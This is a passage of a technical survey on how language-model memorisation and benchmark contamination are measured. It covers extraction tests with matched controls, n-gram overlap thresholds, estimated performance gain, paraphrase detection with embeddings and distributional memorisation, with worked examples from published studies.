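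When Cooper and colleagues used probabilities in place of greedy decoding and held the false-positive rate at 0.1%, they found more memorisation with long continuations than with short ones. After subtracting the false positives, they could claim memorisation for 2.64% of the passages at 50 tokens and 1.06% at 10. Greedy decoding had given the opposite order, since 7.54% minus 1.84% for short continuations is much larger than 0.74% for long ones, but those two results came with very different false-positive rates. So many unseen 10-token continuations are easy to guess that a candidate of that length needed a probability of 0.95 to count as memorised, compared with only about nine in a million at 50 tokens.

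A few contaminated controls can hide much of the memorisation a test would otherwise detect. A thorough search found older text in 12 of the 5,000 controls, and removing those 12 raised the 50-token figure from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate the test allowed.

### Memorised but out of reach

Cooper and colleagues also tested whole books on Llama 3.1 70B. They paired four books that were in its training data with newer books by the same authors. For example, they paired *The Da Vinci Code* with Dan Brown's *The Secret of Secrets*, published in 2025. They slid a 100-token window along each book, with the first 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the continuation, and scored every position. They used the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to a power of ten, as the threshold for the older one.

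Quotations first had to be removed from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the model's training data.

The remaining thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, because even a good model has almost no chance of guessing 50 tokens of a new novel. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. The figure was lower for *The Hunger Games*, at 53.3%, and for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, at 31.3%. The model had memorised almost none of the fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, although that was also in the corpus.

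Most of this text would never appear in practice. A continuation with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ samples for a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand samples a second, that would take almost seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 samples per passage, a user could expect to get 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, or 18.7% allowing five edits. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage extractably memorised only if it passes the matched comparison and a user could extract it within a realistic budget. A search that keeps 800 promising continuations at once recovered some passages that 100,000 samples would have missed, using about as much compute as 20 samples.

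The 68.5% deserves some caution because it depends on the best-scoring passage of one other book, so it has no error rate. *The Da Vinci Code* has also had two decades of reviews, summaries and quotations, which might make its sentences easier to predict than those of a novel from 2025, even for a model that had not been trained on the book. But that explanation would also have to explain why 55.6% of the book still passed when Cooper and colleagues required probabilities 100,000 times higher than the threshold.

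### Completing text that was not there

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, challenge the inference that a model must have been trained on any text it completes word for word. They found passages that a model completed exactly, deleted them from the training corpus and trained a new model, which still completed some of them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with a small OLMo 2 model and describes the basic version in detail. The researchers prompted the model with 25 tokens from training documents and kept cases where it got the next 25 exactly right, many of them software licences and other boilerplate. They then removed every verbatim occurrence of 1,000 of these sequences from the corpus.

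The model still produced some of Liu and colleagues' completions when the filter worked on matches of only five tokens. Given a list of dates from Friday, December 19 onwards, it carried on to the following Friday. Given the letters A to J separated by hyphens, it continued with K. Given Washington's terms of office and the start of Adams's, it added Jefferson and Madison with the right years. It also completed the opening of an online dictionary page about the mushroom *Gyromitra infula*, putting "pronunciation", "translation" and "English dictionary definition" in the right order and the mushroom's name in the right places.

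If a model can do this, a perfect completion doesn't prove that the passage was in its corpus. Cooper and colleagues reply that Liu and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates, which cause the same problem here as they do for counterfactual memorisation. A model that has read slightly different copies of a clause from the US Constitution has, for practical purposes, read the clause. On this view, the completions are examples of memorisation rather than counterexamples. They add that a claim of memorisation always depends on a particular procedure and baseline, so the failure of one procedure does not discredit another.

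The point about near-duplicates seems right for the Constitution, and probably for the presidents, whose dates appear across the web in different formats. It is less convincing for the calendar and the alphabet, which a model can continue because it has learned the pattern. A filter that catches five-token matches should also have removed many of the near-copies, since a passage with one word changed still contains many unchanged five-token runs.

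The matched comparison is the better answer for those cases. Cooper and colleagues informally tried some repetitive strings on Llama 3.1 70B, including "green pizza telescope" over and over, and found that the model continued nonsense as readily as common phrases. Repetitive controls would therefore score as high as repetitive candidates, and the test would give no evidence of memorisation. This works only if the controls are of the same kind as the candidate. A calendar compared with 5,000 ordinary Wikipedia passages could pass simply because it is predictable. The false-positive rate would still be right on average, but it would be a poor guide to whether the calendar was memorised.

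Niu and colleagues' definition makes part of this dispute less important for benchmarks, because a model that answers from a near-copy, or from a hundred pages with the same template, still counts as memorising under the n-gram clause. The dispute matters when someone wants to infer from a verbatim match that the benchmark item itself was in the corpus.

### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

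A verbatim match can have different causes. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) classified all the passages that the Pythia models had memorised. A passage counted as memorised if a model, prompted with 32 tokens of it, produced the next 32 exactly. The Pythia corpus is public, so they could count how often each passage occurred in it.

"Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect" sorts memorised passages into three categories. Recitation is when the passage has at least six duplicates in the corpus, as Bible verses, software licences and web page boilerplate typically do. Reconstruction is when the passage follows a predictable template, so that a model could produce it without ever having seen it. The paper includes only two kinds of template, repeated phrases and sequences that count upwards, such as a chapter index. Everything else is recollection, where the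 passage is neither common nor obviously predictable.

Recitation made up most of the memorised text at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of memorised passages in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model. The share of reconstruction hardly changed, which suggests that even the smallest model could continue simple patterns.

Prashanth and colleagues admit that the boundaries are rough. Much of the code they class as recollected follows templates that their two rules don't cover. The dictionary page about the mushroom would probably also be classed as recollected if it had few duplicates, because it neither repeats a single phrase nor counts upwards. Some of the 11.34% is therefore probably a more complicated kind of reconstruction.

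The same three causes can apply to a benchmark item. A model might recite a question that dozens of websites have copied, or recollect one that appeared on a single page. If the item asks for the next number in a regular series, the model might reconstruct the text of the answer without having seen the item. In that case, reconstruction may be the very ability the benchmark is meant to test.

### Looking for benchmark items

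The Alex question shows why these tests are hard to apply to benchmarks. The answer "mop up" is only a couple of tokens long, and many other SocialIQA answers are also short. Cooper and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test at every length from 1 to 50 tokens. With a single token, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 65% of the continuations from its corpus and 58% of those it could not have seen. The gap was widest at three tokens, but even there the model reproduced about 22% of the unseen continuations. If a model writes "mop up" after the story about the spilled food, that is almost no evidence that the question was in its training data.

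A tester could learn more by asking for the parts of the item that are hard to guess. Given the story about Alex, a model that has only learned how people react to spills might write "mop up", but it is unlikely to write "taste the food" and "run around in the mess" as the other two options, in the same order. The controls could be new questions that are not yet online, written by the same kind of crowd workers under the same instructions. This would still test only whether the model recalls the item, and Magar and Schwartz showed that recalling an item is separate from using it to answer.

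A failed attempt to extract an item proves even less. All 5,000 candidate Wikipedia passages were in OLMo 2's corpus, but with greedy decoding the model reproduced only 0.74% of them at 50 tokens. Treating failure as a sign that a passage was unseen would have given the wrong answer for more than 99% of them. The model may have retained nothing of the passages it failed to reproduce, or it may have retained something that this prompt and decoding rule didn't bring out. The same two explanations are possible for the book *Killer Instinct*, where extraction failed throughout.

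### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A successful attempt can be strong evidence when the recalled text is long and unusual enough. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same.

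OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the original human fix and the tests, and it could change its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged how much specific information the questioned models revealed. The strongest cases were also checked for signs that GPT-5 had given too much away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

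All three models reproduced parts of original fixes or task descriptions. Given only the identifier of a task about usernames in the web framework Django, Gemini produced details of the bug report and the fix, including the exact new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude quoted a comment from the source code of the astronomy library Astropy word for word, together with the lines of code that the fix had removed.

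The GPT-5.2 example is weaker evidence of memorisation than OpenAI suggests. The prompt included most of the task's one-sentence summary, which says that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Many programmers would write an early exit for that case. OpenAI describes the output as the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the new check before the code that looks for the username under another name, while the human programmer put it after. By the definitions above, the output is at best a near-verbatim match, and ordinary skill could explain much of it.

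OpenAI reports no matched comparison with tasks the models could not have seen. Its closest comparison used the same procedure on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases and no model produced a complete fix verbatim. Still, the models are unlikely to have guessed comments, patterns and line numbers, so the conclusion that all three had seen some of this material looks sound. They may have seen it in the projects' public code and discussions rather than in copies of the benchmark, but this makes little difference for a test of problem-solving, because the solution was in the training data either way.

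There was also evidence that the exposure affected scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify, so a capable programmer who didn't already know about it would have failed. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and a guess that the hidden tests would check for it.

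Faulty tasks were another reason for the retirement. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Bad tests could therefore lower a model's score even as recall inflated it. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

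### Detection after reasoning training

Many current models are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and this training can make contamination harder to detect. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models and then tested ten detection methods. They used six benchmarks of difficult mathematics and science questions. They added half of the questions from each benchmark to the training data, with worked answers from a stronger model, and held out the other half.

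At first, several methods based on the model's own probabilities were right about 73% of the time when picking which of two questions the model had seen, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Wang and colleagues then continued the training with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on problems unrelated to the benchmarks. After 156 steps, far fewer than developers commonly use, these methods were close to guessing. After a round of such training, a contaminated model still benefited from the contamination, averaging 45.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through the same stages without the benchmark questions.

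Contamination at the very end of training was even harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues trained a finished reasoning model with 8 billion parameters on benchmark questions and worked solutions, its average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. A detector that looks for verbatim recall scored 50.3%, and almost all the other methods also did little better than chance. The contaminated models had become more confident on both the questions they had seen and similar ones they had not, so there was hardly any difference for a detector to measure.

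## Counting word sequences shared by tests and training text

A tester with access to the training corpus can search it for test items instead of prompting the model to recite them. The usual method is to measure n-gram overlap, the share of an item's tokens that lie in n-grams also found in the corpus. Developers do this before training to remove documents that contain test questions, and again afterwards to estimate how much any remaining matches have raised a score.

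### The calculation

For one benchmark item, the procedure has six steps:

1. Join the question to its correct answer and split the text into tokens. Many testers also convert it to lower case and delete the punctuation.
2. List every n-gram in the item.
3. Look up each n-gram in an index of the training corpus.
4. Mark every token that lies in at least one n-gram found there.
5. Divide the number of marked tokens by the total number.
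6. Call the item contaminated if the result reaches a chosen threshold.

In an invented test item, the model has to pick the right ending for a story. With the correct ending, the item reads "Nadia left her umbrella on the train and called the lost property office", which is 13 words. In this example, each word is one token, and only two sentences in the corpus share three or more consecutive words with the item: "He left her umbrella on the porch" and "I went home and called the lost property office".

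With n = 3, the item has 11 n-grams, and seven of them occur in the corpus. These seven cover "left her umbrella on the" and "and called the lost property office", which is 11 of the 13 words, or 85%. With n = 6, the item has eight n-grams, and only "and called the lost property office" occurs in the corpus, which is 6 of the 13 words, or 46%. A tester with a threshold of 70% would call the item contaminated with n = 3, even though the corpus doesn't contain the story, and clean with n = 6.

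Some developers use other scores, which give different results for the same item:

| Score | n = 3 | n = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens covered | 85% | 46% |
| Share of n-grams found | 64% | 13% |
| Longest matching run, as a share of tokens | 46% | 46% |

The strictest testers flag an item if it shares even one sequence of n words with the training text, instead of computing a score. Under that rule, Nadia's story would count as contaminated at both values of n.

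### Developers' thresholds

OpenAI tried to delete benchmark text from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left many matches in place. Training the model again would have cost too much, so in 2020 its researchers counted the matches that remained. They set n separately for each benchmark, at the number of words that about 95% of its items reach. For ordinary language tasks, they kept n at 8 or above because shorter runs matched by chance, and at 13 or below to keep the search manageable. They flagged any item with at least one match.

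Google used a more lenient rule for PaLM, its large model of 2022. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, say that Google flagged an item when more than 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the corpus, though a summary table in the same paper gives 13 tokens instead of 8. For GPT-4, OpenAI switched to searching for three random 50-character strings from each item.

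For Llama 2, Meta counted the tokens in each test item that fell within runs matching the training text, allowing up to four mismatched tokens. It classed an item as clean if less than 20% of its tokens were covered and dirty if 80% or more were. *Llama 2* (2023) describes trying minimum run lengths from 10 to 50 tokens and checking for an effect on scores at each length. Only two sets of questions showed an effect: HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene, and the humanities part of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

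For Llama 3, Meta shortened the runs to 8 tokens and replaced its single threshold with a separate one for each benchmark. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's researchers chose the threshold that produced the largest statistically significant effect on scores across three model sizes.

These choices give very different contamination rates. On HellaSwag, OpenAI flagged 1.5% of the items for GPT-3, while Meta flagged 8.4% for Llama 2 and 85% for Llama 3. On Natural Questions, the rate rose from about 1% for GPT-3 to 52% for Llama 3. Part of the rise must come from larger training corpora, which contain more text to match, but the rates alone can't show how much.

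The rule for counting overlap can change the result greatly, even on the same corpus. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) counted the training documents that overlap with SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark. A PaLM-style rule with 5-grams and a 70% threshold marked 0.008% of the documents as contaminated, while a Llama 2-style rule with 6-grams and the same threshold marked 76%. Teams that use similar definitions can still get similar results. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) checked Llama 2 with its own method and put the contamination rate for HellaSwag at 8.3%, almost the same as Meta's own figure.

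There is still no agreed rule for measuring this overlap. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) combines 50-character strings with Llama 2's cut-offs of 20% and 80%. For question-answering benchmarks, it checks only the question, since an answer may be just a number or a letter. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) uses GPT-3's 13-word runs. Contamination rates from different developers are therefore comparable only if the rules and settings match.

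### Estimated performance gain

A contamination rate also doesn't show whether contamination changed the score. Developers usually check this with the estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean items.

Let f be the flagged share of the items, D the model's accuracy on the flagged items and C its accuracy on the clean ones. The score on the whole benchmark is a weighted average of the two:

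whole score = f × D + (1 − f) × C

Subtracting C from both sides gives the gain G:

G = f × (D − C), and therefore D − C = G / f

The gap between flagged and clean items is thus the gain divided by the flagged share. For Llama 3 405B on HellaSwag, it is 14.3 / 0.85, or 16.8 points. On Natural Questions it is 0.8 / 0.52, or about 1.5 points. The same calculation for some of Meta's other results gives:

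| Benchmark (Llama 3 405B) | Flagged items | Estimated gain | Gap between flagged and clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (assorted hard puzzles) | 95% | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.3 | 16.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 55% | 8.1 | 14.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 21% | 2.6 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41% | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 0.8 | 1.5 |

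OpenBookQA has almost as large a gap as PIQA but less than a third of the gain, because Meta flagged far fewer of its items. The gap measures how differently a model performs on flagged items, but comparing two models' overall scores requires the gain.

A very high flagged share makes both numbers unreliable. Llama 3 405B scored 85.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, so a gain of 41 points means it got about 45% of the clean items right. Those items make up 5% of the benchmark and may come mostly from a few of its hardest puzzles.

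For several well-known benchmarks, including MMLU and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, Meta could not produce an estimate at all. Even at high thresholds, 8-gram overlap flagged so many items that too few clean ones remained. (SocialIQA did get an estimate, of 2.6 points with 63% of items flagged.)

### Which settings find an effect

Singh and colleagues wanted to know which rule a tester should use. They had no list of truly contaminated items to check the rules against, so they assumed that a good rule flags items on which the model has an unusual advantage. They compared four scores on 13 benchmarks, using four Llama 1 models with up to 65 billion parameters and three Pythia models with up to 12 billion. For each threshold they computed

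z = G / (σ / √N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the whole benchmark and N is the number of clean items. They then kept the threshold with the highest z. Dividing by the error term discourages thresholds that leave few clean items.

Runs of 8 tokens worked better than runs of 10, 13 or 20 on nearly every benchmark. On PIQA, 67.9% of the items had some overlap at n = 8 but only 33.8% at n = 10, and the largest Llama model also did unusually well on the items that the longer runs missed. Counting only n-grams that occur several times in the corpus also missed affected items, so a single occurrence should count. Tolerating a few mismatched tokens made hardly any difference, because the items stayed in almost the same order from most to least contaminated.

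The longest matching run was the most useful score overall. It detected a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other three scores. Singh and colleagues think it works because unrelated fragments can't add up to a high score the way they did for Nadia's umbrella.

With the best settings for each benchmark, Singh and colleagues estimated that contamination raised the largest Llama 1 model's scores by about 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, 18 on HumanEval and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The best thresholds were often low. On MMLU, a match covering 8% of an item was enough, compared with PaLM's 70%. They conclude that many developers had underestimated the effect of contamination. Llama 3's researchers followed much of this advice but scored items by the share of tokens covered, not by the longest matching run. That may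 explain why they got no estimate for HumanEval, MBPP or MMLU, since Singh and colleagues found gains on all three using the longest run.

Later teams have worked more on removing contaminated training documents. If a rule wrongly flags a document, the developer loses only one out of billions, so the rules can be strict. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a score in which rare n-grams count for more than common ones and short items need a closer match than long ones. The developers removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), on a training collection translated into 36 languages, treats a match as contamination only if the n-gram occurs fewer than 10 times in the corpus, since a run that occurs more often is probably a stock phrase. This is consistent with the advice to count single occurrences, because it excludes only common runs.

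### Matches that give nothing away

Training text can share word sequences with a test item without helping the model answer it. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes the test item itself from a paraphrase of it, its source document and a later discussion of the benchmark. N-gram overlap can be high for both the item and its source document, though only the item comes with the answer.

GPT-3's results on DROP illustrate this. DROP asks questions about a passage, often ones that require counting or arithmetic. OpenAI flagged 93% of its items for overlap with the training text. It then checked the matching training documents and found that all of them contained the source passage but none contained the questions or answers. GPT-3 scored 37.0 on the flagged items and 29.5 on the clean ones, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives credit for partly correct answers. The estimated performance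 gain was 7.0 points, although no answers had leaked. Training on the passages might have helped a little, but the prompt supplied them anyway. OpenAI's explanation, that the few clean items came from a slightly different kind of text, seems more likely.

Templates cause another kind of false match. WorldSense, a benchmark of simple reasoning about situations such as the order of objects, builds its questions from stock phrases like "is to the left of the red ball". Meta flagged 73% of the questions as overlapping with Llama 3's training text, and estimated gains of −3.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, −0.4 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 3.9 for the largest. A negative gain means the model did worse on the flagged questions. Memorisation is unlikely to lower scores, so the overlap probably reflected some other difference between the questions.

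Low thresholds make such mistakes more likely, and even a case that Singh and colleagues chose as a likely true match is doubtful. In this GSM8K problem, Henry has 650 wheels and must work out how many will be left after he assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The closest training text mentions 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones didn't, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the larger models used the match. But the training text has the wrong number of cars, and larger models are better at arithmetic anyway.

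Familiar phrases can also help a model choose an answer even when the training text contains no copy of the question. Testers usually score HellaSwag and PIQA by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer texts, so training on common phrases from the right answer may raise that answer's probability. Singh and colleagues suspect this is why the longest-run score did worse than the others on these two benchmarks, and they question whether the extra matches included in the other scores should count as contamination. At least some of those matches would count under the n-gram clause of Niu and colleagues' definition.

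### Easier items and favourable thresholds

The estimated performance gain comes from comparing scores on different questions, and the flagged ones may be easier. People write more about common situations, so questions about them are more likely both to share phrases with the corpus and to be easy. GPT-3 scored 89.9% on the flagged items of PIQA and 79.3% on the clean ones. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop on the clean items. OpenAI reasoned that the smaller model had much less capacity to memorise, and suspected that the flagged items were easier, though it couldn't prove this.

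For Llama 3, the estimated gain on HellaSwag from overlap with training text was 14.8 points for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models and 14.3 for the 405-billion one. In Meta's recall tests on English text, the largest model reproduced 1.13% of the sampled 50-token passages and the smallest 0.26%. If memory were the main cause of the gain, we would expect larger models to gain more. However, they also have less to gain from memory, because they can already answer more of the clean questions. The similar gains make it plausible that differences in question difficulty explain the gain, but they don't prove it.

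Choosing the threshold that gives the largest gain also biases the estimate upward. Suppose a model scores 80% on a 1,000-item benchmark, has memorised none of the items, and is tested with a rule that leaves 200 items clean at random. The true gain is zero, but the estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If ten thresholds gave ten independent estimates, the largest would average about 3.9 points. Real thresholds reuse most of the same items, so the bias would be smaller. Reporting only significant gains doesn't remove it, because estimates that are large by chance are also the most likely to be significant.

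Chance can't explain the result on HellaSwag. If Meta used the usual 10,042 test questions, about 1,500 were clean, and the standard deviation would be at most 1.2 points, compared with a gain of 14.3 points. Gains of one or two points on smaller benchmarks are more doubtful. A tester could avoid this bias by choosing the threshold on half of the items and measuring the gain on the other half.

That would not make the flagged and clean items equally difficult. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a search over many rules could favour one that flags easy items, and that their analysis shows only correlations. The Hubble experiments avoided the problem by choosing at random which test items to insert, but the developers of most models make no such random choice.

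### The rephrased GPQA questions

All of these rules miss reworded test questions. The sentence "Nadia forgot her brolly in the carriage, so she phoned lost property" reveals the answer to the umbrella item but shares no three-word sequence with it, so its overlap score is zero even at n = 3.

In July 2026, a German research consortium disclosed that it had accidentally trained Soofi S, its German and English model, on reworded test questions. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, explain that part of the training data consisted of paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. This is normally legitimate, because many benchmarks include a separate set of questions for training. GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult science questions, has only test questions, but its publishers distribute them in a file labelled "train".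 The consortium's software selected questions by their label, so it included the GPQA questions, both as English paraphrases and in machine-translated German.

The developers saw nothing unusual during training. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the benchmark, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% in the later stage of training, with no jump when the contaminated data was added. Over the same period, its score rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9.0 on the science part of MMLU, so the 11.1-point rise on GPQA-Diamond looked like ordinary progress. Outsiders found the mistake soon after the release by reading the published dataset, and they might never have found it if the data had not been open.

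Droste and colleagues recalculated their averages without the GPQA results. They describe the rise as slow inflation, but it is unclear how much of the rise was inflation, because they had no second model trained without the paraphrases and some improvement was likely anyway.

They now check every dataset against a list based on its original publication, which addresses the cause of this accident. They also plan to screen the final training data for n-gram overlap. That screening might have caught the lightly reworded questions, if enough of the original word sequences survived, but it would almost certainly have missed the German ones. *K2-Horizon* warns that its own search will not find paraphrased or translated items. For a similar reason, the MultiSynt/MT team searched its English documents before translating them.

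*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* describes removing every training document that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark, about 0.13% of the collection, and training new models on the rest. This rules out long verbatim copies of the test items, but a model could still have learned the answers from paraphrases. The experiment therefore does not fully support the paper's conclusion that these models cannot have memorised the items in their tests.

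### Measuring similarity of meaning

Testers can look for paraphrases by comparing meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and gives texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

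Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used this method to search the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates. These are training examples that would teach a model to solve a particular test item even if the wording was different. They searched 1% of the pretraining text and all the data from later stages, about 260 gigabytes. For two programming benchmarks, they asked another language model to judge whether the most similar candidates for each item were duplicates.

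They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. They then tested several developers' published removal methods on these duplicates. The best method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

Similarity searches also produce errors. Between 15% and 40% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were not duplicates, so the second stage was necessary. When checked against 190 pairs that people had labelled, the judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was part of the other. Arena, a site that compares language models, warns that a reworded or translated test question can go undetected by both embedding and n-gram searches.

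Treating every text with the same content as a duplicate counts a good deal of ordinary learning as contamination. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the search found a training example that does this with different code. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a person who had learned it from a textbook would not be cheating on the test. Singh and colleagues raise a similar objection about factual questions, where a model can only know the answer if some training text states it.

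Spiesberger and colleagues' training experiments also show that the estimated performance gain can miss the effect of training on duplicates. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories, with worked answers from a stronger model. Accuracy was 66.0% before training. With one kind of rewording, it rose to 85.8% on the half whose duplicates the model had seen and 86.2% on the other half. A tester who correctly flagged the first half would calculate a gain of about −0.2 points, although training had added 20 points to the score. The clean items are a fair baseline only if training on duplicates of the flagged items doesn't also improve accuracy on the clean ones.

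Some of those 20 points may have come from the worked answers, which could have taught the model how to approach such stories. In a second experiment, closer to real training, the researchers mixed reworded MuSR items into 10,000 ordinary training examples, with four versions of each chosen item, to match the rate they had estimated for MBPP duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse during training.

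On MBPP, exact copies and reworded versions had different effects:

| Olmo 3 trained on half of MBPP | Seen half | Unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.4% (whole benchmark) | 46.4% (whole benchmark) | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, exact copies helped mainly with the copied problems, as one would expect from recall. The reworded versions also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, so the model probably learned something about programming from them.

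## Reliance on frequent phrases

The phrase model answers "mop up" without having seen the Alex question in any form, so its answer does not come from contamination. Niu and colleagues still count this as memorisation, because the second half of their definition covers text with similar n-gram statistics. A developer could not prevent it without deleting ordinary writing about spills.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* shows the difference on SocialIQA. In samples from four training corpora, at most 0.01% of SocialIQA's items shared a run of 13 words with the text. The researchers then measured how closely each corpus matches a benchmark's word frequencies:

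cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, P(w) is the same share for the corpus, and the sum runs over the benchmark's vocabulary. A lower result means a closer match. Among models with 3.36 billion parameters, the one trained on DCLM, the closest match to SocialIQA, scored best on that benchmark. The one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages and the poorest match of the three corpora, scored worst.

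Those corpora differ in many other ways, so the team also selected documents within a single corpus. They kept the 20% of FineWeb-Edu documents that best matched the word frequencies of seven benchmarks. In models with 1.34 billion parameters, this raised the average score on those seven from 59.1% to 61.9%. The average on four other benchmarks, including SocialIQA, rose from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is within the variation between training runs. Better-matched text therefore raises scores, but documents that share a benchmark's vocabulary also tend to share its subjects, and a model could learn either phrases or abilities from them.

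### Phrase pairs and the task-gram model

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, use phrases instead of single words. They define distributional memorisation as the degree to which a model's output probabilities follow the frequencies of related phrases in its training corpus. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take questions with known answers, and pair every n-word phrase in a question with every n-word phrase in its answer.
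2. Keep the pairs that are related in meaning, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The resulting list is the task-gram table.
3. Count the documents in the corpus that contain both phrases, however far apart, and divide by the number of times the question phrase occurs. These ratios make up the task-gram model.
4. Compute the probability that the language model gives to the same answer phrase after the question and any earlier part of the correct answer.
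5. Rank all the pairs in the test by each probability, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the last three steps. The whole answer is the answer phrase, as it is for the short answers in Wang and colleagues' trivia test.

| Question phrase → answer | Documents with both / uses of question phrase | Task-gram probability | Language model's probability |
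|---|---|---|---|
| over the floor → mop up | 300 / 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.20 |
| lost her keys → call a locksmith | 60 / 5,000 | 0.012 | 0.05 |
| failed the exam → study harder | 32 / 4,000 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| borrowed the ladder → return it | 2 / 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the middle pairs. With d as the difference between a pair's two ranks and N as the number of pairs, the correlation is

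ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (N(N² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

Wang and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and to the models' training corpus, the Pile. They put the Pile at about 207 billion tokens, fewer than the 300 billion in Pythia's training run, probably because the figure excludes duplicates. They found no 8-word or 14-word overlaps between the Pile and their four benchmarks, which means long verbatim copies of the questions cannot explain the results.

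| Task | Distributional memorisation | In larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Above 0.35 with three-word phrases, below 0.25 with five-word phrases | Rises |
| MMLU, subjects that mostly need knowledge | Above 0.25 with three-word phrases | Falls |
| MMLU, subjects that need calculation or logic | Weaker with three-word phrases, strongest with five-word phrases | Falls |
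| WMT (translation) | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Not significant | Rankings disagree more |

The pattern is plausible, since the answer to a trivia question has already been written down somewhere, while a translation usually has to be new. But even the strongest correlation, 0.35, is modest, as one ranking accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other (0.35² ≈ 0.12).

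Low correlations are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues treat distributional generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation, so a model that produced random text would count as a strong generaliser. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so the lack of correlation in their results is weak evidence that generalisation drives performance in mathematics.

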